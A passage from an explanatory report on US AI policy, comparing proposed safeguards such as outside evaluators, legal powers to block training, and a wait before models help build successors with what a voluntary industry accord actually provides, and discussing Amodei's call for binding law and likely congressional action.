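| Outside evaluators in every frontier company | Anthropic and OpenAI have let some in, and four other companies have promised outside assessments |
| A legal power to block unsafe training or release, with a set procedure | Congress has not created one |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic is trying 14 days |
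| An antitrust waiver | The accord provides for regular meetings on safety standards but cannot suspend antitrust law |
| A ban on superintelligence | A bill |
| Limits agreed with China | Steps towards an incident hotline |

Amodei asked the government to bind his company and its competitors by law, but the government accepted a promise instead. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a model off the market with a letter, and the accord did not limit that power. Officials can therefore still stop a model when they choose, but they have no duty to stop one that fails a test, and companies lack the clear procedure that Amodei wanted.

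Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. The Congress elected in November could turn the accord into law fairly easily, since six companies have already accepted its terms. A law giving officials the power to block training would be much harder to pass, because legislators would have to agree on which officials should hold it.
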